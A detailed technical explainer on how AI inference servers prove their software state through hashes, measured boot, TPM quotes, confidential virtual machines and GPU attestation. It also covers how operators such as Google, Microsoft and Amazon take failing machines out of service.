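# Integrity attestation and automatic withdrawal of compromised AI inference servers

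## Inference servers, compromise and attestation

An inference server is a machine that runs a trained AI model to answer requests. It usually has several GPUs or other accelerators, the processors that do most of the model's arithmetic. Companies that offer AI models run fleets of these servers. On any of them, an attacker may change the software or read the memory, an engineer may load the wrong settings, or a chip may begin to miscalculate.

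Attestation can detect some of these problems from outside the machine. The machine's hardware signs a record of the software that has started on it, and another computer compares that record with approved values before anyone sends the machine work or secrets. If the record doesn't match, the fleet's control software can automatically withdraw the machine and move its users elsewhere.

AI inference servers are harder to check for compromise than servers that run ordinary programs. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and the software around them has many parts. A wrong answer from a damaged model also often looks much like a right one.

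### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat application, the application encrypts it and sends it to the operator's gateway, the entry point to the fleet of servers. Many operators manage their fleets with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and supervises software across many machines. Kubernetes' *Gateway API Inference Extension* describes a design in which the gateway first selects a pool of servers and then passes the request's details to an endpoint picker, a load balancer for AI models. The picker compares the servers' current performance and cache contents and returns the address of one server. The gateway then forwards the request to that server.

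A serving engine on that server then handles the request. vLLM is a popular open-source engine, and its *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process. An API server process receives the request and converts its text to tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model works on. An engine core process schedules requests and manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server need not reprocess earlier text in a conversation. Each GPU has a worker process that loads weights and runs the calculations.

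One copy of a large model can need more than one machine. vLLM gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes, or about 50 gigabytes per GPU when spread over 16 GPUs. Servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so this copy would typically run on two machines, and a fault in either could spoil the answer.

Some fleets divide the work further. NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* describes this division in the company's Dynamo system. A frontend puts the user's words into a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks the parts of a conversation, and converts the result to tokens. A "prefill" worker processes the whole prompt and builds the KV cache, which is sent directly from that worker's GPU memory to the GPU memory of a "decode" worker. The decode worker generates the answer token by token, and the frontend turns the tokens back into text and streams it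 to the user. Checking the server behind one answer can therefore mean checking several machines, and checking the chat template as well as the model weights.

Operators can encrypt the weights in storage and keep the decryption key in a separate key management service. But the server has to run the model on unencrypted data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, notes that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale. So while a server is working, its memory holds readable weights, prompts and KV cache, and at some point the key too.

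If the provider decrypts the prompt at the edge of its network and then forwards it, an attacker at the gateway can read it even if the GPU server is secure. Alternatively, the user's device can encrypt the prompt so that only protected hardware on the inference server can decrypt it.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the text "hello world" into 64 characters that begin b94d27b9. Capitalizing the first letter gives a digest that begins 64ec88ca and has no visible resemblance to the first. The web tool *SHA-256 Hash Generator* shows both in full. The US standards agency NIST says in its hash standard, FIPS 180-4, that any change to a message will very probably change the digest, and that finding two messages with the same digest is computationally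 infeasible.

An operator can hash an approved file once, keep the result as a reference value, and compare the hashes of later copies against it. A measurement is a hash of a component that the machine records before running or using the component. A mismatch shows that something differs, but not what differs or how much it matters, because a single flipped bit and a wholly different model both produce a mismatch.

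A hash alone is weak evidence if it comes from the machine under suspicion, since an attacker there could send the approved value. A digital signature helps with this. The holder of a private key computes the signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that holder and has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement of who or what a public key belongs to, such as a chip maker's statement that a key belongs to one of its genuine chips. An attacker could also replay an earlier good report, so the party asking for evidence sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a signed reply that contains it.

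The first component to make a measurement has no earlier component to check it. Engineers call it a root of trust, and one definition in NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A hardware root of trust is typically a small security chip, or a part of the processor, with its own signing key. If that key leaks, an attacker can forge reports that pass every check.

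A trusted execution environment (TEE) goes further than reporting. It is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties: even the operating system kernel cannot access the TEE's memory, debugging features are off inside it, and it can produce a signed report of the code it runs. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. For AI, the protected area has to include the GPU, because the weights and prompts are loaded onto it.

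### Five ways a server can be wrong

A server is compromised if an unauthorised party has altered, read or controlled its code, weights, settings or secrets. Servers also go wrong without an attacker, and a hash check detects some of these problems much better than others.

An attacker who can write to the operator's storage could replace the model's weights with altered ones that behave normally on most prompts and badly on a chosen few. Users would then get answers from a model that nobody approved, even though the software running it is genuine. Hashing the weight files before loading them would detect the swap. Checking the weights after loading is harder, because vLLM splits them between GPUs as it loads them and may also quantise them, storing them at lower precision. The bytes in GPU memory then no longer match the file, so the file's hash can't be used to check them.

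Altered serving code can do more damage because the code handles everything. A modified engine could copy prompts to an outsider, leak the weights or edit the answers. A hash check detects such changes well if it covers every component and the changes were made after approval. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about the machines that compile the software. Malicious code inserted there becomes part of the approved version, so the hash check passes. One defence is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results.

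An attacker may not need to alter any files. Serving software parses untrusted input, and a bug in the parser can let a malformed request run the attacker's commands inside the approved program. The harm is the same as with altered code, but the measurements taken at startup still match. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that its design does not prevent vulnerabilities within the application. Because a hash identifies the software version, the operator can remove a version from the approved list once a bug in it is public. If an old, vulnerable version stays on the list, attackers can deliberately start it because it still has permission to decrypt the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

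Wrong settings can spoil answers without anyone meaning harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September of that year:

- Some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change made this worse, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
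- New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden compiler bug, which could drop the most probable next word from consideration.

A hash of the settings would detect a change by an intruder or a stray script, but it would probably have missed all three of these faults. Anthropic had deployed the TPU settings and the new code itself, so their hashes would presumably have been the approved ones, and the long-prompt servers were running as intended but receiving the wrong traffic. Hash checks compare a server with an approved version, which may be wrong. They are more useful for settings with a known safe value, such as whether a TEE is running in a debug mode that lets outsiders watch it.

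Faulty hardware can get the arithmetic wrong even when the program and stored weights are correct, so the hashes still match. Chips correct many errors and flag others that they cannot correct. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reserves the term "silent data corruption" for wrong results that come with no hardware indication at all. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices and says that such errors can affect thousands of users during inference.

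Ordinary hardware tests do not reliably find these chips either. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. When the researchers reran the workloads that had triggered the alerts, some GPUs failed every time, and others in as few as 10⁻⁶ percent of runs. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the GPUs entered service, so passing a test on delivery does not rule out later faults. These findings come from training clusters, and rates on inference servers may differ.

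### Why a health check is not enough

Fleets already use health checks to automatically remove servers that stop responding. An integrity check tests whether a server is still running what the operator approved.

Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* shows how little a server needs to do to pass a health check. With an HTTP probe, Kubernetes sends a web request and counts any reply with a status code from 200 to 399 as success, whatever else the reply contains. If the probe uses HTTPS, Kubernetes doesn't check the server's certificate. A TCP probe succeeds if a network port is open, even if the server closes the connection at once. If nobody has configured a probe, Kubernetes assumes success.

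A compromised server can pass all of these probes. The software under suspicion produces the reply, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to keep it responding. An operator could write a probe that runs a more thorough command inside the container, the package in which the software runs, but an attacker who controls the container may control that command too. The probes also don't measure the quality of answers. In Anthropic's case, even dedicated quality evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting.

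The response to a failed check is also too weak for a compromised server. By default, Kubernetes runs a readiness probe every ten seconds and, after three failures in a row, stops sending traffic to the server while leaving its software running. That suits an overloaded server that may recover, but a server under an attacker's control would still have the weights, the keys and its network access.

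### From measurement to readmission

A system that acts on integrity has to do seven things in order.

1. Measure. The machine hashes its components before they run, and its hardware signs the results.
2. Verify. A verifier, which is a service on another machine, checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
3. Decide. A relying party acts on the verdict. It may be a scheduler, a user's device or, as in NVIDIA's design, a key broker that releases the model's decryption key only after a pass. Somebody also has to choose what happens when no verdict arrives. To fail closed is to refuse service, which means that an outage at the verifier could empty the fleet. To fail open is to carry on, which gives an attacker a reason to block the verifier.
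4. Withdraw. The operator's software stops sending the server requests and cancels its access to keys and credentials. Cancelling access does not erase a key that an attacker has already copied, so the operator may also need to isolate the machine and replace its keys.
5. Fail over. Other servers take on the work. The withdrawn server's KV cache is in its own GPU memory, and copying it from a suspect machine could carry the corruption along. The safer course is to recompute it from the text of the conversation, at the cost of a delay.
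6. Repair. This depends on the cause: a clean installation, a patch, corrected settings or a new chip. It need not hold up the service. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues report, training resumes within an hour of isolating the faulty group of machines, and engineers pinpoint the defective GPU afterwards.
7. Readmit. The server passes a fresh attestation before it receives work again. If its hardware was in doubt it needs tests too, and a GPU that fails very rarely can pass a great many of them.

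### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of source covers the whole sequence, and each answers a different question.

- Specifications define what a machine can report about itself, including through measured boot and signed GPU evidence. They do not show that anyone checks the reports.
- Operators' accounts tell how fleets remove failing machines in practice, though the operators choose what to publish.
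- Published designs for confidential serving explain how a failed check can cut a server off from keys and requests.
- Prototypes test whether measuring weights and serving software is feasible, and at what cost in speed.
- Attack studies ask whether a bad machine can obtain a good verdict, and work on memory faults asks whether weights can change after the check.
- Detection experiments try to recognise a wrong model or a faulty chip from its outputs alone.
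- Fail-over tests measure how long users wait and how much work they lose when a server disappears.
- Incident reports record what went wrong in real fleets, and allow a judgement on whether attestation would have caught it.

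## Specifications: how a server proves what it is running

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general architecture for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it for information, not as a binding standard. It defines the parties and the messages that pass between them, and leaves protocols and data formats to others.

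### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 calls the machine being checked the attester. The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about its hardware, software and settings that is normally signed. The verifier turns this evidence into an attestation result, and the relying party acts on that result. One example in the RFC is a key service, much like the key broker in NVIDIA's design, that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation.

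The verifier relies on information from other parties. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the machine can produce trustworthy evidence, typically by certifying the machine's signing key. A reference value provider, often the software's supplier, publishes the approved measurements.

The verifier and the relying party apply their own policies, which can differ. If a verifier reports that a server runs genuine but old firmware, the key service for a valuable model could refuse that server while a scheduler for a public model accepts it.

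The messages can flow in two ways. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to each relying party, much as a traveller shows one passport at several borders. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways this can fail: the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party finds the result insufficient under its own policy, or the verifier is unreachable. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it. The verifier then returns the result directly to the relying party.

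The choice between a passport and a background check affects how quickly a fleet can withdraw a server. If an attacker takes over a server that already holds a passport, the server can keep presenting the passport until it expires, so the expiry time limits how long other systems keep trusting the server. A background check can use new evidence for every decision, but every decision then depends on the verifier being available. It may also show the evidence to more parties, and that evidence can include software versions that would help an attacker choose a target.

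### Measured boot, step by step

A server starts in stages. Firmware starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. A compromised stage could misreport its own contents, so in measured boot each stage hashes the next one before starting it.

The hashes go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a set of registers, each large enough for one hash. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set these registers directly. It can only send the chip an "extend" command with a register number and a hash. The chip then updates the register:

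new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is the hash function, "old" is the register's current value, and || means joining two strings end to end.

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, describe the process for routers, switches and firewalls. The boot chain in their document is also that of an ordinary Linux server:

1. The machine resets and the registers return to their starting values. A small piece of trusted code runs first, hashes the first part of the firmware and extends the hash into register 0.
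2. The firmware hashes its remaining parts, its settings and the bootloader, extends those hashes, and starts the bootloader.
3. The bootloader hashes the kernel, extends that hash, and starts the kernel.
4. At each of these steps, the code that takes the measurement also adds an entry to an event log, with the hash and a note of what it belongs to.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, but a toy version with two-digit numbers shows how the register works. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the hashes 12, 45 and 83. For each component, the chip multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the component's hash and keeps the last two digits.

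| Hashes, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved boot: 12, 45, 83 | 12 | 29 | 86 |
| Altered bootloader: 12, 46, 83 | 12 | 30 | 93 |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped: 12, 83, 45 | 12 | 67 | 14 |

The altered bootloader changes the second value, which changes the third because each value depends on the one before. Order matters because the chip processes the old value and the new hash differently. If it added the three hashes, both orders would give the same total. With a real hash function, the final value is H(H(H(0 || a) || b) || c), where a, b and c are the three components' hashes.

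An attacker could easily cheat the toy chip by booting the altered bootloader and then extending the register with the hash 35, which would move it from 93 back to the approved 86. With SHA-256, finding such a value is computationally infeasible. The attacker can't wipe the register either, because it resets only when the machine restarts and the trusted first code runs again. The altered bootloader can't prevent its own measurement, because the firmware takes it before starting the bootloader.

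A TPM has between 8 and 24 registers, depending on the model. By convention, most of them come in pairs, with code measured in the even-numbered register and the matching settings in the odd-numbered one. Registers 0 and 1 cover the main firmware, for example, and 4 and 5 cover the loader that starts the operating system. This lets an operator change one class of component without changing the values for the others. A single register may still combine thousands of measurements into one hash, and nobody can work backwards from that hash to the components, so the verifier also needs the event log.

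The code that makes the first measurement is the root of trust, and Fedorkow and colleagues point out that the TPM cannot verify it. Manufacturers have to protect that code in other ways, such as storing it in firmware that nobody can rewrite or checking it with a separate chip, as Google does with Titan.

### Quotes, nonces and reference values

On request, the TPM reads the registers, adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result with an attestation key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is called a quote. Because the chip does the signing, compromised software on the server can withhold a quote but can't alter one without making the signature invalid.

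The server sends the quote and the event log to the verifier, which checks that:

- the signature is valid
- the nonce is the one it sent
- the hashes in the log, put through the extend formula in order, give the register values in the quote
- the important log entries match reference values, and the log as a whole satisfies the verifier's policy
- the evidence arrived within the time limit

Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device that fails any of these checks. The log does not need its own signature, because if an intruder removed an entry, the recalculated value would not match the signed one.

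The device in this design has a second key, which proves its identity. The identity key must sign any challenge a verifier sends, so malicious software could use it to sign a fake quote. The attestation key signs only quotes that the chip itself has produced. Certificates for both keys carry the same serial number, which makes it harder for a compromised machine to pass off a quote from an uncompromised machine as its own.

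The nonce shows when the quote was signed, but not when the measurements in it were taken. If a server started a month ago, most of the hashes in a quote it signs now will still describe the software it started with.

The verifier must also store each nonce it has sent. In a large fleet, an alternative described by Birkholz and colleagues is to broadcast a new identifier to all machines at intervals and have each machine include the latest one in its evidence. The verifier then needs to store only the last few identifiers, however many servers there are. But an attacker who can delay the broadcasts could make the verifier accept old evidence as fresh. Timestamps are a third option, but many trusted execution environments have no trusted clock.

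Suppliers deliver reference values in signed files called reference integrity manifests. During early boot, the same components run once in the same order, so a manifest can list the expected final values. An operating system starts many programs in an order that varies, so there may be no single correct final value. The verifier then has to confirm that the log is genuine and judge its entries one by one. A policy can also accept any value from an approved set, or any version within a range, instead of requiring an exact match.

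### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot, measured boot and attestation are easy to confuse. In secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature on the next and starts it only if the signature is valid. Measured boot records what starts but doesn't block anything. Attestation sends that record to another machine, which can act on it.

A server may be running two-year-old GPU firmware that NVIDIA signed but that has since been found to contain a serious bug. Secure boot may let the firmware run because its signature is genuine. Measured boot records the firmware's hash, but only attestation lets a key service see that hash and refuse to send the weights. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason NVIDIA's design does not rely on secure boot alone, since secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware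 is free of vulnerabilities or has not been revoked.

The methods also support each other. Register 7 of the TPM records the keys and settings that secure boot uses, so a verifier can detect changes to them.

### Measuring files while the server runs

Measured boot usually ends when the kernel starts, but most of the serving stack loads after that. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure the files loaded later. Before a file covered by IMA's policy is run or read, the kernel hashes it, adds an entry to a log and extends the hash into the TPM, typically into register 10. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which connects the record of files to the record of the boot.

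IMA's measurement feature only keeps a record, which a separate verifier has to check. A second feature, appraisal, compares each file with a known-good value stored alongside it and can block access if they differ. Measurement and appraisal correspond roughly to measured boot and secure boot, applied to files.

The files IMA measures depend on its policy. One common built-in policy measures every program that runs and every code library it loads, but it measures other files only when the administrator account opens them for reading. Much of an AI serving engine such as vLLM is written in Python, and the Python interpreter reads those files as data. If the engine runs under an ordinary account, as good practice recommends, this policy could measure the interpreter and miss the engine's own code. It would also miss chat templates and weight files for the same reason. An operator can write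 rules that include all these files, but IMA must then hash very large files.

IMA also measures files, not running memory, so an attack through a malformed request can leave register 10 unchanged. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checks of running memory from their specification because they consider them an open research problem. They also exclude virtual machines and containers, although inference servers commonly use both.

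### Measuring a confidential virtual machine

With a TPM, the verifier has to trust the server's main operating system, including the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). Confidential virtual machines remove the need to trust the hypervisor. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access.

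The hypervisor still has to load the virtual machine's initial contents, so the processor measures them as they are loaded. On AMD chips, a dedicated security processor updates a running hash with the contents and address of each page of initial memory, so editing or moving a page changes the result. When loading ends, it locks the final hash as the launch measurement. In TDX, an Intel-signed software module that the hypervisor can't alter builds a similar launch measurement.

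The initial memory often holds little more than virtual firmware. In that case, the launch measurement covers the kernel only if the firmware checks the kernel against a hash in the measured memory. TDX also has four runtime registers for recording the kernel and later programs. Software inside the virtual machine can extend them as it would a TPM's registers. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so operators usually add a virtual TPM inside the virtual machine.

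Software in the virtual machine can then request a signed report containing the launch measurement, the versions of the processor's security firmware, and a flag showing whether outsiders may debug the machine. AMD's security processor signs the report with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version. Intel's hardware authenticates the report locally, then a separate protected program turns it into a signed quote that a remote verifier can check.

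Both kinds of report have a 64-byte field that the requester can fill with any data, such as a verifier's nonce or the hash of a public key. The virtual machine can create a key pair, keep the private key in its protected memory and put the public key's hash in the report. A key service that accepts the report can then encrypt the model's decryption key with that public key, so that only the attested machine can decrypt it. Without this link, a good report would show that an approved machine exists but not that the key service is communicating with it. Some prototypes use the field for a hash of the model's weights.

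### Attesting a GPU

The GPU has its own processors and firmware, which a report from the CPU doesn't cover. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100, and continued it in Blackwell. The company has published few detailed specifications, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the H100's design from patents, presentations, open-source driver code and their own experiments. Some details remain unclear. For example, NVIDIA's patents assign the attestation report to a different internal processor than a company presentation does.

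Gu and colleagues describe the following sequence:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory loads and authenticates the first firmware. The GPU derives an attestation key from measurements taken at this stage, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies the root, but a compromised driver could supply a false one, so the verifier substitutes its own copy.
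4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the certificates in the chain. This makes it possible to reject a chip whose certificate NVIDIA has withdrawn, even though its signatures still look correct.
5. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
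6. The verifier downloads the manifests for those versions, checks their signatures, and compares each measurement with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.
7. If everything passes, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

The manifests come from a public service that NVIDIA runs. IETF documentation of the service shows separate manifests for each version of the GPU driver, the GPU firmware, the network cards and the switches that connect GPUs. NVIDIA creates the GPU manifests when it builds the driver and firmware. NVIDIA lists six kinds of item that a verifier checks against the GPU manifests: fixed hardware settings, firmware, the hardware's state after initialisation, changing runtime states, driver microcode, and some signed proprietary data.

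A pass shows that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product with approved firmware and settings. The six do not include the model weights or the serving engine's compiled GPU code, so the GPU would pass whether it held the approved model or an altered one.

The final verdict described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes an overall pass or fail and separate results for the nonce, the report's signature, the state of each certificate chain, the match with the manifests, secure boot and debugging. The relying party needs rules for results that require judgement, such as the warning included when NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold.

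An operator can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or run a verifier locally, but the local option still depends on NVIDIA. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can use a local NVIDIA verifier, notes that the verifier gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

### Combining CPU and GPU evidence

Neither report is enough alone. The serving engine and the GPU driver run on the CPU, and prompts pass through the CPU's memory on their way to the GPU. If an attacker controls the CPU side, a genuine GPU with perfect firmware will process whatever the attacker sends it. A confidential virtual machine can also be intact while the hypervisor attaches a GPU with its protections switched off, which would expose any weights copied to that GPU.

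Intel therefore recommends composite attestation. Software on the server collects a TDX quote and the GPU's report and sends both to Intel's service. The service checks the TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and checks the certificate on NVIDIA's signed response. It then issues one signed token with a CPU part and a GPU part, which a key service can test against a single policy. NVIDIA describes a different arrangement, in which its own service checks the GPU and CPU evidence together. The arrangement determines whose keys an operator trusts and whose outage can stop its servers from starting.

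A valid report from the virtual machine and a valid report from the GPU could still come from different servers. Software inside the virtual machine connects the two. On the H100, the driver negotiates encryption keys with the GPU and uses them to protect the data sent between the virtual machine and the GPU. If the launch measurement and later measurements cover the driver and the code that checks the GPU, a remote party has grounds to believe that this virtual machine is using that GPU. Otherwise, the GPU evidence depends on unchecked software.

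Servers that run large models have more devices to attest. A typical H100 server has eight GPUs joined by four NVSwitches, chips that pass data between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, and its trustworthiness depends on every part. NVIDIA's verification tool for these servers first confirms that every GPU and switch is in the right mode. It then attests the GPUs and, if they pass, the switches. Finally, it checks the topology, meaning which device connects to which, and sets the GPUs to ready. Without the topology check, eight genuine GPUs could send data through another device that nobody attested. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run on such a server and notes that users cannot change the tool's built-in policies. Blackwell servers can also encrypt the NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs.

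One request to Intel's service can also cover at most eight GPUs. A copy of a model spread over 16 GPUs in two servers therefore needs at least two attestations, and the operator has to combine them so that a failure in either server withdraws the whole copy. The network between the servers needs protection too. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the manifests the company publishes for some of its network devices, in a format that follows a draft IETF specification.

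### What the deployer has to decide

The specifications don't define which values an operator should approve. Fedorkow and colleagues make the device's owner responsible for deciding whether an authentic, unaltered package is the correct one for its purpose. NVIDIA can supply values for its own firmware, but the operator has to produce them for its combination of serving engine, compiled GPU code, chat template and settings, and update them at every release. The list of approved values also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit it or the verifier's policy doesn't need to break the cryptography. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can require the verifier to pass attestation itself before trusting its results.

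How often to check a server is also an open question. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which adds no delay to individual requests. A server that then runs for weeks would produce no new evidence during that time. Repeating the check every hour could reveal a newly loaded program or a changed GPU setting, but not code injected into a running process. Relying parties can enforce a schedule by refusing results older than a set limit. For devices that malware might take over and keep control of, Birkholz and colleagues also describe a stricter mechanism, a protected timer that restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results about the machine's health.

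When a check fails, RFC 9334 mentions reducing a system's access, taking it out of service or marking it for repair, but doesn't set rules for choosing between them. RFC 9683 doesn't cover communication between the verifier and the relying party. The response should probably depend on the cause of the failure, since a timeout, unlike a measurement mismatch, may not be evidence about the server. If NVIDIA's remote service is unavailable during a composite check, Intel's service returns an error and issues no token, and Intel recommends that client software try again. The operator still has to decide whether a server with an earlier, unexpired pass may keep working in the meantime.

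Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing's threat model excludes attacks on availability, since whoever controls the host can always switch the machine off. Attestation checks can also cause an outage. If an operator installs new firmware across its fleet before adding the new hash to the approved list, every updated server will fail attestation. Neither RFC limits how many servers may be withdrawn at once.

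## Operators' accounts: how failing machines are taken out of service

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have described how they keep customers' work off servers that fail an integrity check. Their accounts cover choices that the attestation standards leave open, such as which system acts on a failure and what happens when a faulty update makes many healthy machines fail the check at once. The accounts describe data centre servers in general, but an inference server starts in much the same way and needs similar credentials. Google gives the most detail, in two documents it last updated in May 2024.

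### Google's sealed credentials

Every machine in Google's production fleet has its own key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a machine that can't use its private key can't work with the rest of the fleet.

Google makes access to that key depend on how the machine started. Titan, the security chip in each machine, protects the credential with encryption and allows decryption only if the machine has booted approved software. Engineers call this sealing. When Google updates a machine's software, the process runs as follows:

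1. Google's automation system tells its credential service which software versions the machine should run.
2. The credential service asks the machine's Titan chip for a sealing key that works only after the machine boots those versions.
3. The service checks that the key's policy matches the intended versions. If it does, the service issues a new credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key, and the machine keeps the encrypted copy on disk.
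5. At later boots, each layer of software measures the next, and the operating system gets the credential only if every measurement fits the policy.

At Google, a machine with an altered kernel may still start, but it has no usable credential, so it can't join its cluster or receive work until automated systems repair it. This happens even if no verifier detects the change. Google calls the check implicit attestation, because a machine that can use its credential must have booted as intended.

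Google also uses sealing to enforce security updates. If researchers find a vulnerability in kernel version A, Google releases version B, gives each machine a new credential that only version B can unlock, and revokes the old ones. Machines still running version A are then out of service until they update. The same method works for boot firmware and for Titan's own firmware. Titan firmware version 7, for example, can obtain keys for versions up to 7 but not for version 8. If version 7 has a severe bug, Google can seal new credentials to version 8, and an attacker who keeps a chip on version 7 can't decrypt them.

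Sealing protects the credential only until the machine has booted. If an attacker takes over the serving engine later, the machine has already decrypted its credential and can probably keep using it until Google revokes it or the machine restarts. Google is also concerned that attackers with physical access could tap the connection between the processor and Titan to capture the decrypted credential, and is working on standards to prevent this.

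### Google's scheduler checks

The second document, Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, covers machines that have several roots of trust. One chip might measure the software that started on the main processor, while another measures the software that started on a network card with its own processor. Before sending work to a machine, Google's job scheduler can challenge all these chips and compare their replies with a policy written for that machine.

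For each root of trust, the policy gives:

- the root certificate that its signatures should lead back to
- its unique hardware identity
- the firmware version it should be running
- the expected measurement of each boot stage it reports
- its name and physical location in the machine, which help automated repair systems find the part

Google generates the policy from its records of the machine's parts and intended software, and signs it. When either changes, Google issues a new policy and revokes the old one.

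The signed policy is stored on the machine it describes. Even if that machine is compromised, it can't alter the policy without invalidating the signature. It could still present an old policy that approved vulnerable software, so each policy has a revocation number, and Google sends verifiers a revocation list in advance. The public keys for checking signatures come with the verifier's operating system image.

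The scheduler doesn't have to contact a policy database, a key server or a revocation service during a check, so an outage in one of them need not stop it from assigning work. But it may accept a revoked policy until the latest revocation list arrives. Google can send urgent updates quickly, but it doesn't say how quickly.

During the check, the verifier sends a nonce to each root of trust through a component such as the machine's management controller. This component only passes messages along, so the verifier doesn't have to trust it. The verifier then checks the signatures, identities, nonces and measurements.

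If the machine passes attestation, it receives user data and short-lived credentials for its task. Google requires these credentials for any meaningful action involving networked services. If the machine fails, it gets no customer work until it passes. Google's repair system receives an alert and automatically tries to reimage the machine, reinstalling its software from a clean copy.

Google runs the check at defined points, including just before it schedules work, so an inference server running a long job could go a long time between checks.

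### When an update causes the failures

Google states that bugs in software rollouts cause most attestation failures. It therefore stops a rollout automatically if attestation failures rise, and alerts its engineers. If reimaging doesn't fix the affected machines, the engineers undo the rollout or release a corrected version. Without the automatic halt, a faulty update could spread through the fleet and disable one server after another, even with no attacker involved.

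This also affects how much an operator can infer from a single failure. Suppose that in one year rollout bugs make 999 machines fail attestation and an attacker tampers with one more. Even if attestation detects the tampering, only one alert in a thousand comes from an attack. Treating every alert as a break-in would waste much work, but automatically reimaging every failing machine could erase the evidence of the attack. Google says only that bugs cause "most" failures, so the actual share of attacks could be far higher or lower.

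The pattern of failures can help operators tell a rollout bug from tampering. If hundreds of machines report the same new hash just after an update, the cause is probably a bug in the rollout. A single machine that fails when no update is under way is more suspicious. An attacker who knows this could wait for a rollout before tampering with a machine.

Signatures can also help a verifier to recognise legitimate updates. In one approach discussed in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021), software suppliers sign individual files so that a verifier can accept new files without already having their hashes. But packages also run scripts that change a machine's settings, and the supplier's signatures don't cover the results. The paper proposes an intermediate repository that rewrites packages so that verifiers can check these changes too. An operator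 that replaces whole system images can avoid much of the problem by calculating the new hashes before the rollout.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft reports that its Azure cloud has millions of servers, with thousands more joining each day and thousands undergoing maintenance. Each must pass a check before it takes customers' work. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a service in every Azure cluster that checks a server's boot log against a policy. For example, it confirms that Secure Boot is on, that its lists of trusted keys are correct, and that debugging is off. A server that passes gets a credential that only it can unseal. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes a root of trust that supplies the service with measurements of component firmware.

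Microsoft responds to a failure more cautiously than Google. It blocks all communication to and from the server and opens an incident, and staff must investigate the cause and repair the server before it can return to service. This preserves more evidence and makes it less likely that a compromised server will return unnoticed. It is also slower, and a bad update could leave staff with thousands of servers to investigate.

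AWS (2024) describes the Nitro System, which underlies Amazon's rented servers. Each server has a controller card with its own processor, and the main processors can't start until the controller has checked itself and the rest of the server's firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, if the controller's own boot software has changed, the data needed to continue stays encrypted and AWS immediately removes the server from service.

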